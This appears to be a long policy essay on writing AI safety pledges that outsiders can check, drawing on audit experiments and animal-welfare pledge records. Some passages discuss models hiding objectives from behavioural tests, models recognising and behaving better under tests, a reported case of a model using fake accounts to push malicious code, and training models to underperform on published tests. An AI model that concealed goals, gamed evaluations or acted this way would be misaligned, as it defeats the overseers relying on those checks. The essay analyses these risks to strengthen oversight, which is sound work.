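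In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a business no longer chooses its own auditor. They ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory normally hired and paid its own auditor.

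Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator renewed every two years and which they could lose for filing false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common type in the study. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

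The researchers randomly put about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, arriving unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

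To check the ordinary audits, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of factories under the old rules. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new rules reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came at least largely from the rules rather than from choosing better firms. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, cut it most.

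Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

The warning matters for AI, but the experiment still bears on how to design AI audits. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and an official body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors in Gujarat already had certificates they could lose and faced limits on repeat business, yet nearly three in ten of the readings that the researchers checked had been falsely reported as compliant. This suggests that AI developers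 should not choose or pay their auditors, and that someone else should repeat part of the auditors' work.

Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI because few organisations can examine a frontier developer, whereas the Gujarat study had 42 audit firms available in its first year. But even with only three qualified auditors, a neutral body could assign them to companies, so a developer could no longer replace an auditor that had criticised it.

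Rechecking would work well for some AI findings and badly for others. A second team could take the same month of logs, count how often a filter ran and compare its count with the first auditor's. But if two teams disagreed about whether the risk of catastrophe was "low", no measurement could show which was right, so nobody could pay them according to their accuracy. An egg farm pays its auditor too, but the next visitor to the barn can easily expose a false report about cages.

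The factories also had a reason to act on honest reports, because the Gujarat regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity. An AI company that hires its own auditor may face no penalty for a bad report, particularly if nobody outside the company reads it.

### Present states and predictions

A farm auditor reports what is in the barn that day. An AI auditor can check some pledges the same way, by finding out whether a filter is running, who can copy the weights, or whether the company finished a test before releasing a model. But many of the most important safety claims are predictions about what a model will do in conditions that nobody has tested, such as when it has more power or sees a chance to act unobserved. Even an auditor with complete access to the company has to infer whether those predictions are correct.

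Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that the usual tests can't rule out the most serious dangers. They note that laws and policies increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape control. Testers mostly gather that evidence by giving the model tasks and observing its outputs. But a model that concealed an objective throughout the tests would leave the same record as a model that never had one, so the record alone can't show that the objective is absent.

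According to the paper, behavioural tests are often good enough for measuring bias or showing that a model has a capability. One successful break-in shows that a model can hack, much as one delivery of caged eggs refutes a cage-free claim. But even a thousand tests without a break-in can't prove with certainty that the model is unable to hack.

The argument holds for a model that conceals its objectives perfectly, but auditors rarely need certainty, and current models may be poor at concealment. For example, an auditor might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would fail four out of five rounds of testing, and a model without one would always pass, then passing one round lowers the probability to about 2%. If a model with a hidden objective would fail only one round in ten, passing lowers the probability only to about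 9%.

The value of a clean result depends on how well the model could hide misalignment. METR could therefore accept a "low" rating because the model's capabilities were limited, even though it found the case against misalignment inadequate. Seth and Sankarapu's objection will become stronger as models improve, unless tests improve as quickly. Models may also recognise tests and behave better during them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree over whether this or better training explains the improved behaviour of newer models.

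The claim that governance "demands" such proof is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, policies and other documents, and compared the access that the evidence for each one presumes with the access independent checkers can normally get. They call the difference the "audit gap". They put California's Senate Bill 53 in their worst category, in which checkers would need a kind of access they don't yet have at scale. But a regulator could find that a company had broken that law by skipping a test promised in its framework, without settling whether the company's model had hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu separate what satisfies a law from what an outsider can verify, and they acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement. Their baseline is also the access that was routine in 2024 and 2025, before Anthropic opened its systems to METR's embedded team.

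One proposal is that auditors supplement behavioural tests by looking inside the model. A *linear probe* is a simple statistical tool meant to detect a property, such as deception, from the numbers the model computes as it runs. In *activation patching*, a researcher copies some of those numbers from one run into another to see which of them cause a behaviour. Auditors could also compare the model's internal workings before and after a stage of training.

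Seth and Sankarapu cite some encouraging results. In one set of experiments, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In a blind exercise, teams with interpretability tools did much better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the necessary data.

Even an accurate probe could be hard to use on a company's real traffic. Suppose 1,000 of a model's million responses are deceptive. A probe that detects 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would catch 950 deceptive responses but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly nine out of ten alarms would be false. An auditor could examine the flagged responses by other means, which is still much easier than reading a million. A harder problem is that researchers build a probe from examples they already know to be deceptive, so it may not recognise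 a kind of deception that nobody has thought of. Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

An audit report should separate its observations from its forecasts. "The filter ran on every conversation in our sample" and "the model is unlikely to resist correction" may both be reasonable conclusions, but a later auditor can verify only the first by checking the same records.

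### Proving that a test took place

Technical tools could let auditors verify some of the claims they now take on trust from a developer. Suppose a company pledges to run a particular biology test on every model before release. Outsiders want to know that the company ran that test on the model it plans to release and reported the actual score, but the company doesn't want to give anyone the model's weights.

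Secure hardware can let outsiders check a developer's test results without seeing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a hash of the weights, a short string of characters calculated from them. Changing even one weight would give a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The developer then runs the test in a sealed part of a chip, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens there. The chip produces a signed record containing the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. Anyone with the chip maker's public key can check the signature. Outsiders no longer have to trust the developer's account of the test, but they must trust the chip maker and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

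A developer can get a similar result with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that running the test on the model with the published hash gives the stated score, without revealing the weights. Outsiders don't have to trust any special chip. But producing the proof takes far more computation than running the test, so the method is hard to use on the largest models.

Either tool would be good evidence that a company kept a narrowly worded pledge, but the company could still test one model and sell another. Outsiders would therefore also need proof that the model serving customers has the same hash as the one tested. The company could also repeat the test and publish only the best result. A model that fails a test four times out of five has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. To prevent this, the company would have to register each test in advance and publish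 the result of every run.

Proof of a model's test results does not show that the test measures the danger. A developer could prove that its model failed fifty biology questions, but the questions might have been too easy, too hard or irrelevant to making a weapon. The developer might also have run the test with the model's usual refusals in place, so the model may have declined questions it could have answered. Experts still have to judge whether the test was good, and they can do so in public only if the developer or the auditor publishes enough about it.

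## Whether verifiable pledges are kept more often

Audits and technical proofs are expensive, and people who ask for them usually assume that companies are more likely to keep a pledge if outsiders can check it. In *Better for Animals*, Animal Charity Evaluators reviewed the research on campaigns aimed at food companies and concluded that these campaigns probably work better when the demand is "simple, tangible, and auditable", as with cage-free eggs. Campaigners may find these pledges easier to enforce because a barn either has cages or doesn't. But the charity acknowledges that some of its conclusions about what makes campaigns work rest partly on theory and expert opinion.

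One way to test whether verifiable pledges are kept more often is to compare cage-free pledges with the Better Chicken Commitment, a standard for chickens raised for meat. Many of the groups that campaigned for cage-free eggs also asked food companies to sign it. It is more complicated to check than a cage-free pledge, and far fewer companies have met it.

### Eggs and chicken compared

A company that signs the Better Chicken Commitment promises to meet five requirements, usually within three to seven years. Its chickens must have more space and better housing, and be slaughtered more humanely. They must also come from slower-growing breeds, because most meat chickens grow so fast that they develop serious health problems. A third party must verify that the company complies.

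Chicken Watch puts the fulfilment rate at 64% for cage-free pledges due by the end of 2025 but, according to Faunalytics, at only 6% for chicken pledges. Of the companies with chicken pledges due by then, 76% had not publicly reported their progress. Some of them may have kept their pledges without reporting it, but only about one in four of the companies that did report had finished.

The 6% mostly reflects North American pledges. Companies had fulfilled 1% of the chicken pledges due in North America and 35% of those due in Europe, and the standard has spread little elsewhere. If those two regions account for all the pledges, about 85% of the ones due must be North American. In Europe the cage-free rate was 70%, which was twice the chicken rate rather than ten times it. The chicken standard has much the same requirements on both continents, so differences in how easy it is to check can hardly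 explain why European companies did so much better. The European rate may overstate how well companies there keep their chicken pledges, though, because the usual deadline is 2026 and companies that chose an earlier one may have been unusually keen.

An early forecast came close on eggs but has so far proved much too optimistic about chicken. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, estimated a 60% chance that companies would follow through on cage-free pledges and a 30% chance for chicken pledges, according to Šimčikas, in *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?*

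### What held the chicken pledges back

Part of the problem was that chicken pledges are harder to check than egg pledges. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates (2026), in *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, explain why The Humane League's British branch had expected faster progress. A company reporting on eggs has to answer only one question, while the chicken standard involves several, and some companies found that they didn't really know where their chicken came from. Shoppers can also check eggs more easily, because EU law has required a label showing the farming method since 2004, and there is no equivalent for chicken.

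On paper, though, the chicken pledge had the stronger provision for checking, but companies can neglect that provision too. Campaigners may count a cage-free pledge as fulfilled based on a company's announcement, whereas the chicken standard requires third-party verification. The restaurant group Big Mamma France has met every requirement except that one, according to Ethical Marketing News' *ChickenTrack 2025 Shows Steady Progress on Broiler Welfare*. It might have passed under the looser rule for eggs. Compassion in World Farming found in the 2024 edition of ChickenTrack, its tracker for these pledges, that auditing was among the requirements on which retailers, caterers and manufacturers had made the least progress.

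The gap doesn't seem to be due mainly to the number of requirements. If a company had a 64% chance of meeting each of five requirements, and the chances were independent, it would have an 11% chance of meeting all five, which would explain nearly the whole gap. But the 2025 edition of ChickenTrack, which assessed 107 influential European signatories, found low rates for each requirement separately. Only ten companies had fully met the requirement for natural light, the one most often met. Nine had fully met the one for enrichment, which means objects such as perches that let birds behave more naturally. Eight had switched completely to stunning birds with gas before slaughter, and eight gave all their birds enough space. Three had met the whole standard. A pledge that covered only natural light would therefore have had a fulfilment rate of about 9%, though most of these companies still had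 until the end of 2026.

The campaign for better chicken is also younger. British campaigners began opposing cages in the 1960s, while the chicken standard dates from 2016 or 2017. Companies do need time. Faunalytics cites a finding that leading American restaurants and convenience stores took an average of 6.57 years to fulfil their cage-free pledges. But the campaign's age can't explain why some requirements advanced so much faster than others. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates give these estimates for British chicken production:

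| Requirement | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural light and enrichment | Absent for the vast majority of birds | About 95% of birds |
| More space | About 95% of production at the old density of 38 kg of bird per square metre | About 80% at 30 kg per square metre |
| Slower-growing breeds | 4–5% | About 10% |

The restaurant industry puts the current share of slower-growing breeds even lower, at 5%. The campaign had been running for the same length of time for every row of the table, and the same farms could have made all three changes.

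An auditor can check breed by reading the chicks' delivery notes and comparing their hatch and slaughter dates. Companies already measure it closely. KFC in the UK and Ireland, for example, reported that 0.7% of its chicken came from slower-growing breeds. Of the 107 companies in ChickenTrack, 36 reported that less than 10% of their chicken met the breed standard, including 17 that reported zero. The standard was clear enough for these companies to publish how far they were from meeting it.

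Restaurants say they can't get enough of the slower-growing birds. KFC, Britain's largest chicken chain, buys only about 3% of the country's chicken, according to Foodservice Footprint's *the battle for the future of chicken welfare*. It therefore can't easily change what farmers raise. Slower-growing birds also occupy sheds for longer. In one study the restaurants cite, they took 44 days to reach slaughter instead of 39. New sheds need planning permission, which is hard to get in Britain.

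But supply depends partly on what buyers will pay. The supermarket Waitrose raised its share of slower-growing breeds from 14% to 100% in one year. In the Netherlands, several large retailers decided in 2012 to stop selling conventional chicken, and the industry then changed rapidly. Farmers there could invest without fearing that their customers would go back to cheaper birds. British farmers have had no such assurance, because Tesco, Sainsbury's, Morrisons and Asda never signed the chicken standard.

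The remaining factor is cost, which can differ greatly between the two pledges even when prices rise by the same percentage. Faunalytics reports that cage-free eggs cost at least 8% to 19% more to produce, and chicken that meets the standard 6% to 22% more. If a fried chicken chain spends £50 million a year on chicken and £1 million on eggs, and both prices rise by 15%, the chicken pledge costs it £7.5 million a year and the egg pledge £150,000.

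The companies that did switch breeds were also better able to pass on the cost. Waitrose's customers will pay more for better chicken, and most supermarkets can sell both a cheaper and a more expensive range, which a restaurant with one kind of chicken on its menu can't do. America's National Restaurant Association openly objects to the cost, calling the standard "not economically sustainable for the restaurant industry". The British restaurants put more emphasis on supply and carbon emissions, though some campaigners suspect that their real concern is price rather than emissions. Faunalytics reports that British companies have resisted the change of breed mostly because it costs producers more, and cites an estimate that shoppers would have to pay about 8.5% more to cover it. Cost fits the pattern better than difficulty of checking does, but it is still an inference that cost is the main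 reason companies haven't switched.

### When a company gives in

In a 2023 reply to *Corporate campaigns work*, the former Humane League campaigner Tyler Johnston had already suggested that most companies respond to a campaign by comparing costs. They give in if they expect resisting to cost at least as much as doing what the campaigners want. He called this an oversimplification, drawn from his experience and not from statistical analysis.

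Giving in to a campaign for cage-free eggs costs a food company little and, just as important, the cost is limited. The company can start buying the eggs within weeks or months and pays perhaps 10% to 20% more for one ingredient. Bad publicity and lost business from a moderately large campaign can easily cost it more than that.

Johnston doubted that the same was true of AI. Google held more than 90% of the search market, yet it treated the arrival of a chatbot in Microsoft's rival search engine, Bing, as an emergency. If a developer could lose its place in a hugely valuable market by falling slightly behind, there might be no upper limit to what a safeguard could cost. A campaign would then have to threaten enormous losses to make a company accept any safeguard that slowed it down.

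Jamie Harris, who had written the original post, replied that the race gives campaigners leverage, because a campaign that might delay a company by even a few months would be surprisingly powerful if the company can't risk falling behind. Johnston partly changed his mind. He wrote that he was much less certain than he had been a few weeks earlier, because fierce competition makes bad publicity and other setbacks more damaging to a company, as well as making safeguards a greater disadvantage.

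Suppose each month of delay costs a developer $1 billion, and campaigners want it to spend an extra two weeks testing each model before release, at a cost of about $500 million per model. If the campaign would otherwise delay the company's next model by a month, perhaps because key staff leave or a regulator steps in, the company should agree, because resisting would cost it $1 billion. Doubling the value of a month doubles both sums and leaves the decision unchanged. But if the campaign can only cause $20 million worth of embarrassment, the company will refuse, and it will have more reason to refuse as the race gets more valuable. Harris's reply therefore depends on campaigners being able to delay a developer, and few campaigns have shown that they can.

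Johnston later applied similar reasoning when he chose the coding start-up Cognition as an early target. He wrote that campaigns against larger companies probably take more resources to win, and that Cognition was too small to safely ignore one.

The comparison of costs also suggests that AI developers will keep cheap pledges and drop expensive ones. Most of the companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework have done so, and publishing a document costs little. The leading developers have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and a pause could cost a great deal. However, the pledges to pause were also harder to check, because each company judged for itself whether the conditions had been met. The figures on chicken breeds are useful because the AI record alone can't separate the effect of cost from the effect of being hard to check.

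### Clear pledges that companies gave up

Some companies have also given up pledges that had a definite date and were worded clearly enough for a tracker to count. The postponed, undated and withdrawn pledges that Foodservice Footprint lists from the latest EggTrack report add up to 140 of the 852, or about one in six.

Companies have delayed or qualified cage-free pledges before. In 2013 the hotel group Marriott pledged to go cage-free by 2015. It missed that date without much comment and, after one day of campaigning in 2018, pledged again for 2025. Burger King moved its cage-free deadline from 2017 to 2025. Walmart made its 2025 goal conditional from the start on supply, affordability and customer demand.

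Šimčikas describes how prices affected the American pledges. When bird flu made ordinary eggs expensive, the price gap narrowed and more shoppers bought cage-free eggs. Retailers saw those sales rise just as campaigners were asking them for pledges. When ordinary eggs became cheap again, many shoppers switched back, and farmers slowed or cancelled plans to convert barns. Keeping the pledges had become less attractive, although they were as easy to check as before.

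Progress also varies between kinds of business that made similar cage-free pledges. The latest EggTrack report gives average cage-free shares of 93% for retailers, 90% for restaurants, 85% for manufacturers and 68% for catering and hospitality. Ease of checking doesn't clearly explain these differences. Customers can check supermarket eggs more easily than the eggs in restaurant or hotel meals, yet restaurants are only three points behind retailers, while catering and hospitality businesses are 25 points behind.

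The largest retreat has been from the Better Chicken Commitment. In February 2026, eight businesses that own or franchise 18 restaurant brands in Britain, including KFC, Nando's and Burger King, withdrew from it together. UKHospitality's *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress* gives the requirement to buy only slower-growing breeds as the reason. The businesses cite estimates, from a study for the poultry industry's European trade body, that these breeds produce 24.4% more greenhouse gas emissions and that a full switch could cut European poultry production by as much as 44%. If these estimates are roughly right, the companies had made conflicting promises on chickens and emissions.

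Nando's left the pledge even though it had reached 92% on the requirement for more space, according to Foodservice Footprint's *chick n mix*. The pledge counted as kept only if every requirement was met, including the one on breed, so progress on space alone could not have fulfilled it.

The eight businesses dropped the standard, which outsiders could check, in the year when many of its deadlines fell. They replaced it with a promise of "continuing to improve the welfare of chickens in their supply chain". They say they will go on reporting through existing channels, but the new promise commits them only to effort, with no figures or date, so it would be very hard to show that a company had broken it.

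### Do pledges get hens out of cages?

Fulfilment rates don't show whether companies would have changed anyway. Mendez and Peacock (2023), in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, tried to find out by comparing pledges with hen housing in 44 countries from 2006 to 2018. For each country and year, they recorded the percentage of hens in cage-free housing and the number of cage-free pledges companies had made by then. They also recorded whether a law banned battery cages and how many birds had died in bird flu outbreaks.

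Mendez and Peacock used a model that separates lasting differences between countries from changes within each country over time. A simple comparison between countries would be misleading, because Swedes may care more about hens than Americans do and so have both more pledges and fewer cages. They also used data on pressure campaigns to test whether companies were making pledges because cage-free eggs were already becoming easier to buy, and found no evidence of this.

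Each additional pledge in a country raised the cage-free share of its hens by an estimated 0.035 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.06. At that rate, about 29 pledges would move 1% of a country's hens out of cages. Because national flocks are large, 16 pledges that companies made in Canada in 2017 would still mean better housing for nearly 147,000 hens.

The result depends on the choice of model. In two simpler models, the effect was 0.014 points and not statistically significant. The estimated effect of cage bans within a country also varies widely, from almost nothing in the preferred model to a gain of 5.2 points in the simpler ones. Mendez and Peacock had technical reasons for their choice, including that the simpler models don't restrict percentages to between 0 and 100. They describe their confidence in the findings as moderate.

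Most countries don't publish how much more cage-free eggs sell for, so the model's estimate of the pledges' effect may include changes that higher prices caused. The model also counts a small chain's pledge the same as a giant supermarket's, so the average effect is probably smaller than the effect of a large buyer's pledge. The main analysis leaves out Germany because it imports so many eggs, though including it gave similar results. The data end in 2018, before most of the pledges' deadlines.

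Coefficient Giving's *A case study on corporate campaigns for farm animal welfare* reports that the cage-free share of hens in Europe has risen from 42% to 64% and credits the campaigns for much of the increase. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded many of those campaigns. Laws restricting cages also spread during the period.

The 44-country study is reasonable evidence that cage-free pledges do some good, but it can't show that checkable pledges do more good than vague ones, because it includes no vague pledges. A study that compared the two would still have two problems. A company may agree to precise wording because it already plans to deliver, in which case the wording didn't cause the result. And trackers can count a pledge as kept only if they find evidence, so pledges that are hard to check will seem to fail more often even if companies keep them equally often. Animal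 Charity Evaluators similarly warns that campaigns may look more effective than other kinds of advocacy partly because their results are easier to count.

### What checking adds

When people can check a pledge, they can detect a failure, compare companies and blame the right one. Without figures on breed, KFC could have said it was making good progress, and few people could have contradicted it. When companies call the switch impossible, campaigners can also use the figures to point to Waitrose as a counterexample. The comparison is limited because Waitrose charges more, but it shifts the argument from whether a switch is possible to who should pay for it.

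Blaming a company for delaying a pledge sometimes gets it to commit to a new date. After the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize postponed its 2025 cage-free deadline in the United States, a campaign got it to adopt a new deadline of 2032, but that is seven years later than it first pledged.

How much blame hurts a company depends on whether its customers know and care about the problem. Faunalytics reports that 46% of surveyed customers of a large American grocery chain said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if their store broke a cage-free promise. People who say this often buy the cheaper eggs anyway, but most at least know what a cage is. In January 2026 The Humane League's British branch surveyed 754 people about chicken. Chicken welfare mattered to the purchases of 83%, by their own account, but only 37% said they had heard of the problem with fast-growing breeds, and Archer-Zeff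 and Chappell-Bates think the true figure is lower. The campaigners now see this lack of awareness as their main obstacle.

Better evidence makes people more likely to notice a broken pledge, but it does not make the consequences for the company any worse. It may encourage a company to withdraw early, if managers can see that next year's figures will show a failure and expect less criticism for leaving than for missing the deadline. KFC reported 0.7% compliance with its breed pledge when most of its customers had probably never heard of the issue, so publishing the figure may have hurt the company far less than changing its chickens would have.

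## Writing AI safety pledges that outsiders can check

Better wording makes a broken promise much harder to deny, and campaigners and officials can ask for it with little effort. It can't guarantee that a company keeps its promise, because it doesn't make an expensive safeguard any cheaper.

### A vague pledge, rewritten in four steps

Suppose an AI developer pledges to "test our models thoroughly before release." Nobody could show that the company had broken this pledge, because even an afternoon of questions counts as a test and the company decides what "thoroughly" means. Wang and colleagues had the same trouble with the White House pledges, which left open how much testing the companies had to do.

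The drafter should start by naming a specific act the company will perform. For example, the company could promise that before anyone outside it uses a new model, it will test whether the model helps people with basic scientific training plan a biological weapon. It would run the test on the final version, with the model's usual refusals removed. An auditor could then look for this test in the company's records and compare its date with the release date. The company could not count other work as testing, and a last-minute change to the model would slow it down because it would have to run the test again.

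"New model" also needs a definition. Wang and colleagues point out that the July 2023 White House pledges covered models more powerful than the industry's best, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a developer whose models trail the industry's best could keep releasing them without having to test any. The September wording covers each company's next flagship but misses a smaller model that is unusually good at biology. The safest definition is any model with newly trained weights, though the company then has to test some harmless models too.

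The next addition to the pledge is a measurable standard. Companies that sign the current Better Chicken Commitment promise at least eight hours a day of light at 50 lux or more and at least three inches of litter, which an inspector can check with a light meter and a ruler. An AI pledge could cite a published test by name and version, and state how many people take part and what score counts as dangerous. Two competent testers would then run much the same test, and the company would give up the chance to pick an easier one or to redefine "dangerous" after seeing the score.

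An outside evaluator then has to decide whether the model crossed the line. Desai argues that evaluators should disclose their commercial ties before they start, and that a firm's objectivity is in doubt if it helped design the safeguards it examines. Evaluators must also be able to stand by a finding when the developer disputes it. Outside evaluation is probably the hardest step for a company to accept, because the company has to show outsiders an unreleased model and let them make a decision that could delay the launch.

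The company will reasonably want a time limit for the evaluator, perhaps 30 days. But if the company may release the model once the time runs out, it has a reason to hand over documents slowly. The 30 days should therefore start only when the evaluator confirms that it has everything it needs.

Finally, the pledge needs a publication date and a rule for silence. With all four additions, it might read:

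> Before anyone outside our company can use a model with newly trained weights, an evaluator that [body] assigns to us will test the final version, with its usual refusals removed, under version 2 of [protocol]. The evaluator will decide whether the model is dangerous by the protocol's definition and publish its decision at least seven days before release. If we release the model without that publication, we have broken this pledge.

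Anyone with a web browser can now tell if the company skips the process. The last sentence also establishes in advance whether missing information counts as failure. Under the White House pledges, the people scoring them had to decide that. The drawbacks for the company are that it can't stay silent about an awkward result and that its rivals learn about each launch a week early. The evaluator could still withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, as long as it says it has done so.

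Even this version of the pledge commits the company only to testing. The company could let the evaluator publish an alarming result and release the model a week later without breaking the pledge. Anyone who wants the company to hold back dangerous models has to ask for that in a separate sentence, and that promise will probably cost the company the most to keep.

The text is also much longer than the original. Wang and colleagues suggest putting such details in an appendix to keep the main pledge readable. If a company will accept only part of the longer text, the named act and the dated publication are the best parts to get first. Outsiders who can read the results can at least criticise the test and the judge.

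### Promising to use tests that nobody has approved yet

Sometimes a drafter can't cite a good standard because experts haven't agreed on one. Chicken welfare campaigners, for example, knew that the usual breeds grew too fast, but not which alternatives were healthiest.

The campaigners solved this problem by relying on a certifier. In March 2016 Global Animal Partnership (G.A.P.), whose welfare ratings the supermarket Whole Foods uses, announced that it would require every chicken farm in its programme to raise slower-growing breeds by 2024, according to ASPCA's *Major Animal Welfare Certification Program Pledges Higher Welfare Standards* (2016). The campaigners' joint letter to food companies, *Better Chicken Commitment* (2019), then offered them a pledge to buy only G.A.P.-certified chicken by 2024. Companies were promising to use breeds that G.A.P. would choose after a study at the University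 of Guelph in Canada.

In his 2023 exchange with Jamie Harris, Tyler Johnston wished that AI had an equivalent. A developer could promise to put all its future models through tests approved by a trusted body and publish the results, even if the body had not yet approved any tests. The body would not write the tests itself. Johnston reasoned that a food company would not tie itself to one breeder forever, and that campaigners would worry about the breeder lowering its standards. A developer and its critics would have similar doubts about relying on one testing organisation. He said he didn't know the field well enough to be confident in the idea.

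The chicken pledges show that the method can work as a way of drafting pledges. G.A.P. published its first list in December 2021, cutting the number of eligible breeds from 27 to 11. More than 200 companies had made pledges by then, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon backed animal welfare group pushes slow growing chickens*. The list could also grow. WATTAgNet's *GAP narrows list of broiler breeds eligible for certification* reports that G.A.P. invited breeding companies to submit more birds for testing. The current pledge names 19 approved breeds, including some that passed other tests.

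But the first list came only about two years before 2024. Some pledges, such as Natural Grocers' *Better Chicken Commitment*, give 2026 as the deadline for breeds, and WATTAgNet's *Slower growing broilers coming in 2026* called even that date a "sizeable challenge" for the industry. The study apparently took longer partly because the researchers tried to answer the breeding companies' objections, and those companies then dismissed the results. Cost was probably a bigger obstacle to switching breeds than the late list.

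A similar delay would matter more in AI, where a developer might release several models while the certifier was still deciding. The pledge should therefore include a fallback. For example, the company could promise to use a named existing test until the certifier approves a better one, and to adopt the approved test within 90 days.

### Who could approve the tests

No existing body is ready for this job, though several could do part of it.

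A June 2026 executive order lets the US government spend up to a month before release vetting the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, if the developer agrees, Newsday reports. But in September a coalition was still asking the administration to publish its framework for these reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If a company promises to pass a review whose criteria are secret, outsiders can check only that the review took place. The criteria could also change with the administration.

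The UK's AI Security Institute is financially independent of developers, but it needs their cooperation and would have to publish the terms on which it works.

METR has the expertise, but it is small and has ties to Anthropic. It also designs tests itself, so in Johnston's analogy it is more like a chicken breeder than a certifier, and it would sometimes have to approve its own work.

Wang and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports partly to help its members meet their voluntary pledges. But those members are the developers whose models need testing, so the forum has the same weakness as the egg farmers' cooperative that certifies eggs.

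Accountants have decades of experience with rules on independence. Desai describes a new service from the AICPA, an American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. But Desai also says that accountants and technical evaluators each lack some of the other's expertise.

For now, it may be best for organisations such as METR to write the tests and for a public body such as the UK institute to approve them against published criteria. The certifier can be useful without being perfectly independent. G.A.P. had close ties to a supermarket that sells chicken, but it still cut the number of eligible breeds by more than half.

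### Passing the test while the danger remains

A company can do exactly what it promised without achieving what the drafter wanted, as cage-free pledges show. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare?* concludes that hens are better off without battery cages, because they can walk, spread their wings and lay their eggs in nests. But a cage-free farm may still cut hens' beaks and starve them to make them moult, and the egg industry still kills male chicks. Some studies have also found more damage to the breastbone, skin and feathers in cage-free systems. Death rates have been slightly higher too, though they seem to fall as farmers gain experience. A farm with all these problems would still pass an audit that checks only for cages.

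"No cages" is still a good proxy, since it is easy to check and usually means a better life for the hen. AI tests may be worse proxies, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the questions in a published test while leaving it able to answer similar ones. The certifier can make this harder by publishing the method but keeping the questions secret.

A narrow pledge may also draw effort away from whatever it leaves out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in employment contracts. In its model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, but the employer can measure the results of only some. A bonus for a measured task leads the worker to spend more time on it and less on the others. If one of those other tasks is essential, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

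Holmstrom and Milgrom use home renovation as an example. A homeowner can easily see whether the builder finishes on time, but finds it harder to measure courtesy or attention to detail. Rewarding punctuality could therefore lead to quick, careless work, which may be why renovation contracts seldom reward it. Contracts for commercial buildings often do, because the buyer can specify and monitor the quality of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

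The same thing could happen to an AI developer's safety team. Suppose the team divides its time before a launch between a published biology test and an open-ended search for other dangers. Both are essential, so suppose the safety gained equals the weeks spent on one multiplied by the weeks spent on the other. The numbers below are invented.

| Company and pledge | Weeks on the test | Weeks on the search | Safety gained |
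|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company, no pledge | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Careful company, pledge covering only the test | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Careless company, no pledge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Careless company, pledge covering only the test | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Careful company, pledge that also reserves five weeks for the search | 9 | 5 | 45 |

With the narrow pledge, the careful company does four more weeks of work and ends up slightly less safe. The same pledge makes the careless company much safer, because it was hardly doing any safety work before. The argument for a fixed wage depends on workers doing a reasonable amount of good work without a bonus, and some AI developers may not do the equivalent safety work without a pledge. The narrow pledge can also make the careful company safer if the tasks support each other, for example if staff who run the biology test learn methods that help them search for other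 dangers.

The last row suggests a way to get the benefit of a precise pledge without most of the harm. An open-ended search is hard to score, but an auditor can check that the company set aside time and staff for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could do this by giving the search to a separate team whose budget doesn't depend on test scores.

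### Precise rules and broad standards

A precise rule, such as "run version 2 of this test", is easy to check but may soon be out of date. Once every new model gets full marks, the test can't show which of them are more dangerous. A broad standard, such as "use the best available tests", can last for decades, but somebody has to decide which tests are best. If the company decides, outsiders still have to take its word that it kept the pledge.

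Developers have some good reasons to revise their frameworks. They write the frameworks for models that don't exist yet, so they can easily put a threshold in the wrong place. A safeguard may turn out to block thousands of legitimate biologists and hardly any attackers. A company that still had to run its 2024 tests in 2027 might be wasting the time of staff it needed elsewhere. But a company may also want a revision because a safeguard has become expensive or a rival has dropped its own, and it can call that change an update too.

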